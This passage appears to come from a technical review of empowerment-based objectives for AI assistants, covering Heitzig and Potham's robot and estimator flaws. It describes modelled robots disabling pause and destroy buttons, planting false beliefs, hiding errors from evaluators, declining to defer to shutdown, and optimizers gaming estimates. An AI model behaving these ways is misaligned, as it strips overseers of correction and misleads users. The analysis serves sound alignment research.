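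Counting goals gives a robot a reason to ask for confirmation. This is an advantage over maximizing channel capacity, which doesn't account for mistakes. But the model assumes that mistakes in successive answers are independent. Someone who presses the wrong key will probably notice when the robot asks again, but someone who has misunderstood what A does will confirm the same mistake every time. The robot would help that person more by describing the consequences of A than by repeating the question.

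In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham also hypothesize, without formal analysis, that the robot will withhold things people could use to harm themselves unless it believes they most probably won't. The reasoning is the same as for the coma pill, where a brief gain in options has to outweigh the risk of a permanent loss.

### Pause buttons and destroy buttons

The same reasoning applies when a person might destroy the robot itself. Heitzig and Potham imagine a robot with a pause button, whose effect the person can reverse, and a destroy button, whose effect is permanent. The robot can disable either button. The robot's help increases the number of goals the person can attain, and each working button adds another thing the person can do.

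In the 2025 example, the person can attain 100 goals with the robot's help, and γ is 0.99. The robot expects the person to use each available button with a 1% chance at each step. It disables the destroy button no matter how little its help is worth, but it also disables the pause button only if the person could attain about one goal without its help. If the chance of using the destroy button falls to 0.1%, the robot leaves both buttons working as long as the person could attain at least about 92 of the 100 goals alone. A robot whose help is needed for ten of the goals would therefore still disable the destroy button at this lower chance.

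The destroy button resembles the coma pill. It adds one option to about a hundred, and using it causes a permanent loss. A pause causes a smaller loss because it can end, but the robot may still disable the pause button. In a simulation for the 2026 paper, the robot's help raises the person's power from 90 to 100, and the robot disables both buttons if it expects the person to pause it more than about one step in eleven.

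Heitzig and Potham describe their robot as corrigible, mainly because it asks for confirmation before irreversible actions. They also acknowledge that it would sometimes refuse "to be destroyed or even paused." They are unsure whether this is undesirable, since the robot would refuse only when doing so increases human power as the objective measures it.

The robot's behaviour is partly defensible. Someone who relies on a machine to move or breathe would not want to destroy it with a careless press, and designers already put covers over dangerous switches to prevent such accidents. But a cover still allows a deliberate press, while the robot in this model removes the option entirely. It has the same reason to do so whether the press would be accidental or deliberate, because it counts the loss of its help either way. The model also has no intermediate option, such as a destroy button that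 requires confirmation.

More importantly, the model leaves out the main reason to want a destroy button, which is that the robot's objective or world model might be wrong. In the model, the robot's help always increases the person's power, so people are never better off without it. A robot with a wrong objective or world model might greatly overestimate how much it helps. The robot also has more reason to disable a button the more often it expects people to use it, even though frequent use may be a sign that something is wrong with the robot. Disabling the button is a failure of corrigibility, even if doing so sometimes protects someone.

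In an appendix to their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham propose a way to protect people from a system that fails, which might also solve this problem. The designers could make the robot assume that at every step it has a small chance of becoming permanently corrupt and then trying to minimize human power. A destroy button would then have obvious value, provided that the human model also predicted that people would notice the corruption and press it. Heitzig and Potham do not calculate how this would change the robot's treatment of the two buttons. The designers would also have to set the chance of corruption themselves, because a robot that estimated its own reliability could decide that the chance was zero.

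### Penalties for what can no longer be reached

Another approach is to penalize irreversible change directly. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, were looking for a way to stop an AI from, say, breaking a vase on its way across a room. They subtract a multiple of the following penalty from the AI's reward:

penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

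R(x, s) is the chance of ever reaching state s from x by the best possible route, or a discounted version in which slower routes count for less. The baseline can be, for example, the state the null policy would have led to. Simpler penalties depend only on whether the AI could get back to the baseline, so they are as large for one broken vase as for a hundred. The relative reachability penalty grows as more states become unreachable. The review *Low impact agency* (2023) places relative reachability in the same general class as attainable utility preservation.

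Relative reachability detects losses that empowerment misses. If an assistant walls up the library and opens a new room in its place, the person still has four rooms and 2 bits of capacity. Relative reachability penalizes the loss of the library and gives no credit for the new room, so the penalty averaged over the five rooms is 0.2.

The penalty doesn't prevent the assistant from handing over the fifth button, though. Krakovna and colleagues measure what the AI can reach, but suppose a designer measured what the person can reach instead. After receiving the button, the person can still enter all four rooms and can now also end everything. No state has become harder for them to reach, so the penalty is zero.

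A refinement of the penalty could catch the danger. Krakovna and colleagues account for delayed effects by also comparing how events would unfold if the AI did nothing further. If the person presses the fifth button once in a thousand steps on average and γ is 0.99, the average reachability of each room over that future falls by about 9%. But to calculate this, the assistant has to predict what the person will do. If its model of the person predicts that they will never press the button, the penalty is zero again.

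The choice of baseline also determines whether the AI interferes with irreversible things that people want to do. In one small simulated world, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt toward a hungry person. If the AI compares the present with the starting state, it takes the sushi off the belt, because nobody can restore the sushi once it is eaten. Comparing the present with what would have happened without the AI removes this incentive but creates an incentive for the AI to undo its own effects. An AI rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back to be smashed, as it would have been if the AI had done nothing.

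Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step. Harms later suggested the same kind of short-term baseline for changes in values. This baseline has a weakness when doing nothing is dangerous. A self-driving car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so it would receive no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats.

They also tested whether the penalties would lead an AI to disable its off switch. With the baseline in which the AI never acts, penalizing only losses of reachability led the AI to disable it, presumably because an AI that keeps running can reach more states than one that has been switched off. When the penalty covered any change, including gains, the AI left the switch alone. In another simulated world, where an interruption left the AI stuck instead of ending the run, the loss-only penalties did not lead it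 to disable the switch. Penalizing gains would be a poor choice for an assistant, because opening a locked door for someone increases what they can reach.

Developers of current AI agents can use a simpler safeguard. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts the actions an agent takes through software tools into five classes, according to what the user could restore or compensate for afterwards. By default, the system asks for approval before any action in the three classes that are hardest to undo. It doesn't require an estimate of anyone's power, but it isn't meant to replace judging how severe an action's effects would be. It also checks only the agent's own actions, so it would let an assistant give a person the fifth button, because the assistant can take the button back until the person presses it.

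## Real control, believed control and what the person is told

Measures of power depend on links between what a person does and what happens next, but people can use those links only if they know about them. For example, someone who doesn't know that a switch will burn down the house may start a fire by accident. A score can therefore exceed a person's real control when they have options they can't use, believe they have control that they don't, or control only what they see and hear.

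### Options that nobody can use

Cannell's cryptocurrency keys are an extreme case of an unusable option. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* points out that, measured by the number of characters someone would have to type, the billions those keys unlock are as accessible as the money in their own bank account. Channel capacity counts this option because it treats the person as a box outside the world that might output any sequence. Cannell would count only the states that a person could plausibly reach, given a realistic model of how much they can work out.

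An AI could also create such options. For example, it could give someone a control panel for the universe that is too complicated for them to operate. They could technically bring about anything, but nearly every combination of buttons they are likely to press would make more paperclips.

A smaller panel with 1,024 codes shows how the measures treat this problem. Four of the codes each open a different room, and every other code makes a different number of paperclips. The person is equally likely to want any of the four rooms. Without labels they type codes at random, but if someone labels the four useful codes, they type the right one every time. The last column uses ζ = 2, no discounting, and the four rooms as the only goals.

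| Panel | Empowerment (bits) | Effective empowerment (bits) | Goal-attainment power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 10 | 10 | −18 |
| Four useful codes labelled | 10 | 2 | 2 |

Adding the labels does not increase channel capacity. It lowers effective empowerment by 8 bits, because that measure is higher when typing is less predictable. An assistant that maximized effective empowerment over a single step would therefore have a reason to remove the labels.

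Goal-attainment power rises by 20 bits, which gives an assistant a reason to label the panel or teach the person to use it. Harms's measure of the principal's power also favours labels, since it is zero without them because what the person types doesn't depend on what they value. But both results require the human model to be right about what the person knows. If it wrongly predicts that they know the codes, the unlabelled panel also has a goal-attainment power of 2 bits.

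### Control that people only believe in

People often overestimate how much control they have. The psychologist Ellen Langer named this the illusion of control in 1975. In one of Langer's experiments, people who had chosen their own lottery ticket asked more than four times as much to sell it as people who were given one. In a 1979 experiment by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson, students chose whether to press a button and then saw whether a green light came on. When the light came on 75% of the time whatever they did, students who were not depressed tended to think they had some control over it.

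The button in that experiment carries no information about the light, so empowerment and effective empowerment are both zero. But an assistant rewarded for how much control people report could score well by often making pleasant things happen without giving anyone a say in them.

Effective empowerment can also be too high, because it measures association rather than cause. An assistant might work out which room someone wants and open its door whichever button they press, as the mind-reading servants did with Queen Alice's meals. If the person still presses the button for the room they want, their presses match the doors that open and the score is still 2 bits. Channel capacity is zero in this case, because its calculation varies the presses independently of the person's wishes.

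Training on people's judgements creates a similar problem when they see only part of what an AI did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses simple examples in which an AI works in a computer terminal and a human evaluator sees only a log of the results. Training on the evaluator's preferences can teach the AI to hide error messages, so that the evaluator overestimates how well it did. If the evaluator is too sceptical, the AI may instead learn to avoid being underrated by filling the log with detail the evaluator would rather not read.

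One proposed repair, from *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), is to have a second AI monitor the first. The monitor reads the full record of what the first AI did and writes a critique of anything deceptive. A verifier then checks the critique against the record. If the evidence supports it, the monitor gains reward and the first AI loses some. This could expose a hidden error message, but it would do less for someone who saw every message and misunderstood what they could do about it, because the record of the AI's actions doesn't show what the person understood.

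### Control over observations only

Cannell notes that in a world made of text, an echo command would nearly maximize empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues first defined it, by the effect of a person's actions on their own senses. The command prints whatever someone types. With 32 keys, each keystroke selects one of 32 symbols and so carries 5 bits, which means 20 keystrokes carry 100 bits. That is fifty times the capacity of the four working doors, even if the computer does nothing else. A mirror shows people their movements in the same way, so an assistant that maximized this version of empowerment might surround its user with mirrors and echoing screens.

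The usual fix is to measure states of the world instead of observations. The mirror then adds almost nothing, because the reflection only repeats the position of the body, which the state already includes. The echoing screen is harder to exclude, because its text is also part of the world. A designer has to leave the screen out of the state or use a measure that counts only things people might want.

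Measuring states also gives credit for effects that the person will never notice. A hallway switch that turned on a lamp in another country would add to the person's empowerment, even though someone who never sees the lamp cannot learn what the switch does. The repair for mirrors and echoes can therefore give people more options that they cannot use.

### Commitments and false beliefs

An assistant can make options usable by telling people what it will do. Suppose two corridors lead to a room, a robot will unlock only one, and a person has to choose a corridor before finding out which. They reach the room half the time by guessing, and every time if the robot commits in advance to unlocking the left corridor. With four rooms arranged like this, the commitment raises the person's goal-attainment power from log₂(4 × 0.5²), which is 0, to 2 bits, although the robot unlocks the same corridors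 either way.

Heitzig and Potham prove a general version of this result. A robot with their objective never loses by binding itself to the policy it would have followed without a commitment, and it usually gains. A robot that maximizes channel capacity has no incentive to commit itself, because its objective does not model what people believe. The proof assumes a single, perfectly rational person who thinks the robot might do anything it has not ruled out. It also assumes that the robot maximizes fully, which Heitzig and Potham advise against.

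Nobody can explain a complicated policy in full, so another option is a robot with a few buttons, each of which commits it to a different policy. The robot would choose the policies that together serve the widest range of goals. It could start by picking a few goals at random and finding the best policy for each. It would then group every goal under the policy that serves it best, find the best policy for each group, and repeat these two steps until the groups stop changing.

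These commitments would make the robot easier to use, but the proof assumes that the robot can bind itself. An irrevocable commitment would also bind the robot to any mistake in its world model, so a principal would be safer if people, but not the robot, could cancel the commitment.

The same objective can reward lying about other people. Heitzig and Potham expect, though they have not analysed it formally, that their robot might give people false beliefs about each other's behaviour when true beliefs would lead to worse results. Suppose two neighbours depend on a flood wall that either can repair, and each would rather leave the work to the other. If each independently repairs it 70% of the time, the wall goes unrepaired 9% of the time. If a robot falsely told each neighbour that the other was away, both would repair the wall every time and keep their houses dry, so their measured power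 would rise.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for this but have not tested it. The penalty would lower the robot's score according to how far people's beliefs about others' behaviour diverge from the human model's predictions. In the example, the model predicts that both neighbours will repair the wall. If each neighbour thinks there is only a 10% chance that the other will, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits per person. Heitzig and Potham also hope the penalty would encourage the robot to share its predictions with people.

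The penalty would miss many false beliefs. It covers only beliefs about other people's behaviour, so the robot could still get the wall repaired by falsely warning of a storm. It compares beliefs with the robot's predictions rather than with the facts, so a robot with a mistaken model of people could lower the penalty by spreading the mistake. The robot also has to estimate what people believe, and an error in that estimate could hide a false belief completely.

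A robot could even reduce the divergence by changing how people behave. If it convinced everyone in a town that their neighbours cheat, and they began cheating in response, the belief would come true and the penalty would disappear.

### Why a well-meaning AI might hide information

In these examples, a flawed score rewards the assistant for misleading people. But *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that an AI that fully shares a person's goal may also do best by hiding things from them. In these games, the person and the AI receive the same reward, only the person knows what that reward depends on, and each sees only part of the world. An action interferes with observation if the AI could have taken another action that told the person more and had the same effects on the world and the reward.

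Sharing the person's goal often makes an AI more open. In one example, an AI tries to install software on a machine that keeps no log by default, and succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the person should not run it, and both get 0. If the AI turns logging on, the person runs the experiment only after a success, for an average of 0.5. The AI therefore does best by revealing its errors, whereas training on an evaluator's approval can reward hiding them.

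Emmons and colleagues identify three reasons for an AI to interfere anyway. One is to communicate something the AI knows and has no other way to tell the person. Suppose a person asks for a list of the available versions of a program, and only the AI knows which versions are compatible with the rest of the system. Its best action is to remove the incompatible ones from the list. This reason disappears if the AI can send messages freely and the person understands them. Whether the removal counts as interference also depends on the definition, since a person who knows that the AI always removes incompatible versions can tell from the shorter list which ones work.

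An AI may also interfere to find out what someone wants. Suppose a person is choosing between two computers that are both built for ordinary processing, and the AI needs to know whether they would prefer one built for graphics. If it makes one look like a graphics machine, the person's choice reveals their preference. The AI doesn't need this trick if it and the person can communicate freely.

The third reason is that people make mistakes, and it can apply even when both sides have the same information. Suppose a command has two settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values. A short summary says only which setting is better, so its reader knows only that the better setting is worth 4 on average. The results below use the model in which people choose the better option more reliably when its advantage is larger,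 with β = 1.

| What the AI shows | Person chooses the better setting | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Full manual | 86.5% | 3.86 |
| Short summary | 98.2% | 3.93 |

The summary does slightly better because it keeps people from treating a small difference as unimportant. This result depends on a specific model of human error, and Emmons and colleagues did not test it on people. The recommended six-option menu raises a similar issue if the assistant leaves out options that still exist.

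They also simulated a choice among five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The person sees the first number for every product, and the AI sees the second for some of them. The AI can hide products, and the person then chooses among the rest.

When the AI saw the second number for two products and the simulated person chose almost at random, the AI did best by hiding four of the five products, which amounts to choosing for the person. In this extreme case, hiding four products raises the expected value from 1 to about 1.21. For someone who reliably picks the product with the highest number they can see, it lowers the expected value from 1.33 to 1.21. The score counts only the value of the product, so taking away the person's choice does not by itself lower the AI's score.

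Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception, because someone who knows the AI's policy can still assign correct probabilities to what they haven't seen. Users of real assistants rarely know the policy. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could show when they are withholding information and let users override the withholding.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) applies the same idea to shutdown. An AI can act immediately or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off, and each has seen only part of the evidence. If the AI has good evidence that the action will help and knows that the person's evidence suggests it won't, waiting could lower the payoff they share. So even an AI with the right goal may have a reason not to defer.

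Telling people everything can also fail when an adversary learns it too. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) studies contests between an attacker and a defender. In some of them, an AI can help the defender without helping the attacker only if it reveals some information and withholds the rest. An informed AI that shares the defender's objective can even leave the defender worse off, because the attacker anticipates what it will reveal. A rule of always disclosing everything would therefore be too simple, although a rule with exceptions is harder to check.

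### Measurements in deployed assistants

*Who's in Charge?* provides the most direct evidence about real users. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. This definition concerns what happens to people, not what they are able to do. Someone who sends an AI-written message that misstates their views could still have written their own, so channel capacity would not reflect the loss.

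The classifiers looked mainly for potential disempowerment, since a transcript rarely shows what someone values. Severe potential to distort a person's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The assistant usually created this potential by flattering users or expressing unjustified certainty, rather than by making things up. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

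In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief. Some users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of such beliefs. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message the assistant had drafted, which they later regretted. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret something may never return to the conversation to say so.

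An assistant should not learn about control from user approval alone. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, approval gave some warning of harm that users recognized, but none of false beliefs they still held. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average where users had acted or made judgements against their own values, often because they had noticed and regretted it.

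People who rate conversations are not typical of all users, and the researchers could not see how the same people would have rated a better reply. Disempowerment potential became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the cause was new models, changes in who gave feedback, or users becoming more willing to discuss their troubles.

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested assistants directly in *HumanAgencyBench*. They gave 25 language models 500 simulated requests for each of six behaviours they consider supportive of human agency, and used another language model to grade the replies.

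| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for a crucial missing fact | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respecting an unusual preference, such as a love of palindromes, even when it costs money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out the one false claim in a paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
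| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or adviser | 33.0% |

Most replies to the misinformation test neither corrected the false claim nor repeated it, so a user who believed the claim would still believe it. Models that did well on one behaviour often did badly on another. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. Newer models sometimes did worse than older ones. Three Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. Newer and more capable models have since replaced the ones tested, so the scores may not reflect how assistants behave today, but they are evidence that agency support can decline between versions.

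The grades depend on what the researchers count as support for agency, and each test covers a single reply to a simulated user. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that an experienced user may prefer a good guess to a clarifying question. They also warn against training models to raise the scores. A model trained that way might learn to ask questions whose answers it already had, which would slow its users down without giving them more control.

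## How an optimizer can exploit an estimate of empowerment

In most of the examples so far, the assistant could calculate a person's power exactly. In practice it has to use an estimate, and an optimizer searching for high scores will tend to find situations where the estimate is too high.

Calculating empowerment exactly is usually too slow. Mohamed and Rezende (2015) point out in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that it also requires the probability that each action leads to each state, which an agent in an unfamiliar world doesn't know.

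A better estimator would stop an assistant from exploiting states that the old estimator overrated, but it would not help with the board of useless switches, because the true empowerment there is high.

### Counting where random actions lead

The grid assistant that Du and colleagues trained used the simplest estimate, based on N random trajectories:

estimate = log₂(number of distinct end states)

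The estimate cannot exceed log₂ N, so with the 1,000 trajectories used it could reach at most about 10 bits. The method also misses options that take skill. If there are five possible moves at each step and only one ten-move sequence opens a safe, a random trajectory will open it about once in ten million tries. An assistant trained on this estimate would therefore lose almost no reward by welding the safe shut.

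In continuous worlds, Du and colleagues used the variance of the end states, which has two parts:

total variance = variance caused by the actions + variance that remains when the actions are fixed

Variance in where a person ends up can come from their choices or from chance, and only the part from their choices reflects control. Suppose a person's choices contribute 4 units of variance on a dry floor and random slipping contributes 1. On an oiled floor, their choices contribute 1 and slipping contributes 9. Total variance rises from 5 to 10, so an assistant that maximized it would oil the floor. If the effects of choices and slipping are both normally distributed, the person's actual control falls from about 1.2 bits to 0.1.

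A designer with a simulator could fix this by replaying the same actions many times and subtracting the variance that remains. But variance would still measure how far apart the outcomes are rather than how many the person can choose between. Someone who can reach only the two ends of a ten-metre corridor has 1 bit of control and a variance of 25, while someone who can stop at any metre mark has about 3.5 bits and a variance of only 10.

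Du and colleagues report one case in which an inaccurate estimate made an assistant do harm. The variance method had a slightly lower success rate on the grid, which they attribute to the assistant occasionally blocking the person's goal because of the inaccuracy. It is less clear whether inaccuracy also caused their lander to hover, because exact empowerment might have favoured hovering too, and they didn't check.

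### Reading the action back from its result

Mohamed and Rezende instead train a neural network, called a decoder, to work out from the start and end states which actions the agent took. If q is the probability that the decoder gives to the actual actions, then

I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[log₂ q(A | s, S′)]

The right-hand side equals the true mutual information only if the decoder's probabilities are correct. Otherwise it is lower.

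On the four-button panel, H(A) is 2 bits if the person presses every button equally often. A perfect decoder gives the correct button a probability of 1, so the second term is zero and the estimate is 2 bits. If the doors are hard to tell apart in the camera image and the decoder gives the correct button a probability of only 0.4, the estimate drops to 2 + log₂ 0.4, or 0.68 bits, although the doors work as well as before. If the assistant then adds a coloured light to each button, the estimate returns to 2 bits even though the person gains nothing.

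An assistant trained on this estimate therefore has an incentive to make the person's actions easy to infer, whether or not those actions matter. It would also undervalue help whose effects are hard to recognize, such as advice that changes a decision weeks later.

The inequality also requires the correct value of H(A). Mohamed and Rezende's agent chooses its own actions, so it can know how varied they are. An assistant has to estimate H(A) for a person and can overestimate it. If someone presses one button 90% of the time but the assistant believes they press all four equally often, a perfect decoder gives an estimate of 2 bits when the effective empowerment is 0.63 bits.

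To make the calculation fast enough for planning, Mohamed and Rezende then train another network to predict the empowerment of each state. They train it by minimizing squared error, so its output can be too high and is no longer a guaranteed lower bound. In problems small enough to compute empowerment exactly, their agents behaved as they would have with the exact values. However, the agents were empowering themselves, so there was no other person whose actions they could make easier to infer.

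### Picking the true future out of a sample

A contrastive estimator compares the future that really followed an action with K − 1 decoys from other occasions. With f as the network's matching score, the standard version, called InfoNCE, is

I(A; S⁺) ≥ E[log₂( e^f(A, S⁺) / ((1/K) Σⱼ e^f(A, Sⱼ)) )]

The sum covers all K candidates, including the true future, so the fraction is at most K, which it reaches when the true future has all the weight. The estimate therefore cannot exceed log₂ K, or 8 bits with 256 candidates. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) proves that InfoNCE is a lower bound and describes it as having low variance but high bias.

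The table shows the average estimate from a perfectly trained network for a panel on which the person presses every button equally often and each button has a different outcome.

| True information (bits) | 4 candidates | 64 candidates | 256 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 5.94 | 7.76 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 8.00 |

With 256 candidates, an assistant could cut a person's control from 20 bits to 10 and lose only 0.24 bits of measured empowerment. A small improvement elsewhere would outweigh that loss.

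The top row falls short of 2 bits even where the ceiling would allow it, because decoys sometimes show the same open door as the true future. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) argues that this shortfall remains for any finite K. It also gives a formula for the highest possible estimate, which comes to 1.19 bits for 2 bits of information and four candidates. The four-button panel reaches 1.32 bits, so the formula can't hold in general, but the paper is right about the shortfall.

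The ceiling does not directly limit the assistant in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, because the assistant's reward is the difference between two matching scores, neither of which is divided by a sum over candidates. However, adding the same amount to every score for one situation leaves the standard loss unchanged, so training doesn't determine that amount. If the amount varies between situations, the assistant can raise its reward by moving to situations where it is high.

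Myers and colleagues reduce this risk by training their networks to match futures to situations as well as situations to futures. With perfect training, the only remaining error is a single constant, which they say does not affect what the assistant learns. That is true if every interaction lasts equally long. If the assistant can influence the length, a positive constant rewards it for prolonging the interaction and a negative one rewards it for ending it early. Imperfect training could also leave errors that differ between situations. The method keeps retraining its networks on new experience, which should correct these errors in situations the assistant often visits.

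### Estimates that can overshoot

Other neural estimators avoid the ceiling by comparing real pairs of actions and outcomes with shuffled pairs, which combine an action with an outcome from another occasion. Two common versions, written with natural logarithms, are

I ≥ E_real[f] − ln E_shuffled[e^f]

I ≥ E_real[f] − (1/e) × E_shuffled[e^f]

One nat, the unit these formulas use, is about 1.44 bits. MINE, a widely used neural estimator, is based on the first formula. The second formula, called NWJ after its three inventors, is lower but easier to estimate without bias. Both are lower bounds if the averages are exact, but a program has to approximate them from samples, and the second term of each formula can depend almost entirely on rare events.

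If a person using the panel with 1,024 codes types every code equally often, the true information is 10 bits. Even with a perfect network, a program that checks 256 shuffled pairs has a 78% chance of finding no pair that happens to match. It then has nothing to subtract, and the NWJ estimate is 11.4 bits. About 19% of the time it finds one match, and the estimate is 5.7 bits. The average over many batches is correct, but if developers select an assistant on a few lucky batches, it will look better than it is.

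Song and Ermon prove in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (2019) that the variance of this estimate is at least (e^I − 1)/n, where I is the true information in nats and n is the number of shuffled samples. The standard deviation is about 2.9 bits in the example, and would be at least 92 bits if the person had 20 bits of control.

MINE's errors are also biased upward for a fixed network, because its formula subtracts the logarithm of a sample average, and that logarithm is too low on average. Poole and colleagues note that the resulting estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) describes the extreme case, in which a network gives its highest possible score to every real pair in the sample and zero to every shuffled one. The estimate then equals that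 highest score, however little mutual information there is. A network that has memorized its sample could come close to this.

They also prove a limit that applies to every method. Suppose a procedure promises, whatever the data are like, that its result will be below the true mutual information at least 99% of the time. Given N samples, with N at least 50, its result will almost always be below

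2 ln N + 5 nats

A million samples can therefore guarantee at most about 47 bits. Guaranteeing 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples. A person flipping the useless switches passes 47 bits after only 16 steps. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives a related proof that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the amount of information.

The theorem limits what anyone can guarantee without assumptions about the data, but an estimate could still be accurate. McAllester and Stratos propose estimating H(S) and H(S | A) separately, each with a model that predicts states, and subtracting. In their tests this gave realistic values for large amounts of information, but the difference is not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound on the true value. An assistant could raise the estimate by bringing about states that the model for H(S),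 which isn't given the action, predicts badly, since poor predictions make H(S) look larger.

Song and Ermon tested several estimators for consistency, using images of digits and objects. Two independent copies of a problem should contain twice as much information as one. When the information was large, however, the estimators that compare real and shuffled pairs gave nearly the same value for both. An assistant trained on such an estimate would get almost no credit for giving a person a second, independent set of controls. An estimator built from generative models, which learn to produce the data, passed this test almost perfectly but reported information between unrelated images. An assistant trained on that estimate could be rewarded for control that doesn't exist.

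### Ants that pose instead of walking

The best evidence that agents exploit these scores comes from skill discovery, in which a simulated robot learns behaviours without an external reward. The program picks a random label z, called a skill, and rewards the robot according to how well a decoder can infer z from the states the robot visits. This maximizes a lower bound on I(Z; S), the mutual information between skills and states.

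*Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports that two established methods, DIAYN and DADS, taught a four-legged robot called Ant to hold different poses without going anywhere. The decoder can tell skills apart if each has its own set of joint angles, and poses are easier to learn than walking. Once the decoder can identify every skill, the score is at its maximum and walking can't raise it.

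The estimate may have been correct, because the robot did control its pose. A difference of one degree adds as much mutual information as a difference of ten metres, as long as the decoder can detect it. The result shows that an optimizer will produce trivial differences when they are the easiest way to raise its score.

For assistants this remains an inference, since the Ant's designers wanted it to walk, not to help a person have useful choices. The inference is still fairly strong, because an assistant with a similar reward could use the same shortcut, for instance by tilting a lamp slightly differently after each of the person's actions. The evidence that an assistant would exploit a contrastive network's errors is weaker, as it comes from the mathematics of the estimators rather than from watching assistants do it.

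### Estimates for language-model agents

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) applied contrastive estimation to text. Their method, EELMA, measures how much a language model's own actions influence later states. They used it to evaluate agents, not to train them.

Counting how often each state occurs is unreliable when states are described in text, because the same state can have many descriptions. For example, a program might count "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different states. EELMA first converts descriptions into lists of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers.

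Song and colleagues checked the method on small grids and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three rods. Both are small enough for effective empowerment to be calculated directly. The rank correlation between the estimated and true values ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. The estimates stayed accurate when another language model reworded the descriptions, while direct counting became much less accurate. In web-browsing and tool-use tasks, agents with higher estimated empowerment tended to perform better.

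This is good evidence for EELMA as a measurement, but the agents were trying to complete tasks and were not rewarded for a high estimate. A correlation of 0.9 on ordinary behaviour is weak evidence about how an optimizer would behave, because the optimizer would look for exceptions to the correlation. In conversation, for example, an assistant might change its tone or formatting according to the user's last word. The user's words would then measurably affect the text without giving the user any more control over its content. Whether this would raise EELMA's estimate depends on how much of the style is preserved when the text is converted to numbers.

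Song and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can contain a leftover error that depends on the situation, and they expect it to vanish at the best solution as the number of candidates grows. But more candidates alone would not remove it. Their loss works in only one direction, so adding the same amount to every score for one situation leaves the loss unchanged, however many candidates there are.

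Ellis and colleagues trained their coding assistant using a cruder estimate of empowerment, the improbability of the person's next words according to a language model. This estimate will be too high for anyone whose style the model predicts badly, such as a programmer with unusual habits, even if their choices have no more influence than anyone else's.

### Testing the repairs

Some repairs make the estimator itself more accurate. Ryu and colleagues add an extra possibility, which they call an anchor, that none of the K candidates is the true future. The network must then learn the actual probability ratio, without the arbitrary offset, because adding a constant to its scores would give the anchor the wrong probability. This method gave the most accurate estimates in their tests, but it doesn't prevent an assistant from seeking out unfamiliar states where the network makes mistakes.

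Song and Ermon reduce variance by clipping the ratios for shuffled pairs, so that rare matches can't dominate the average. At similar bias, this cut the variance by nearly two orders of magnitude compared with NWJ. But an optimizer could exploit the clipping, because it limits only the term that the formula subtracts. Suppose the network gives every pair, real or shuffled, a score of 12, and the clipping limit is 5. The estimate is then 12 − 5 = 7 nats, or about 10 bits, even though the scores contain no information. Song and Ermon train the network with a separate loss that would discourage such scores on familiar data, but an assistant could look for unfamiliar states that produce them.

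Another option is to train several estimators, called an ensemble, and reward the assistant according to the lowest estimate. This works well against independent errors. If each of five estimators has a 10% chance of overrating a useless state, all five will overrate only one such state in 100,000 on average. But an optimizer that searches a million useless states would still find about ten. More importantly, estimators of the same kind make the same mistakes. Five decoders would all decode the coloured lights easily, and five contrastive estimators with 256 candidates would all be capped at 8 bits. An ensemble of different kinds would be safer, but if it included one of these contrastive estimators, the lowest estimate could still never exceed 8 bits.

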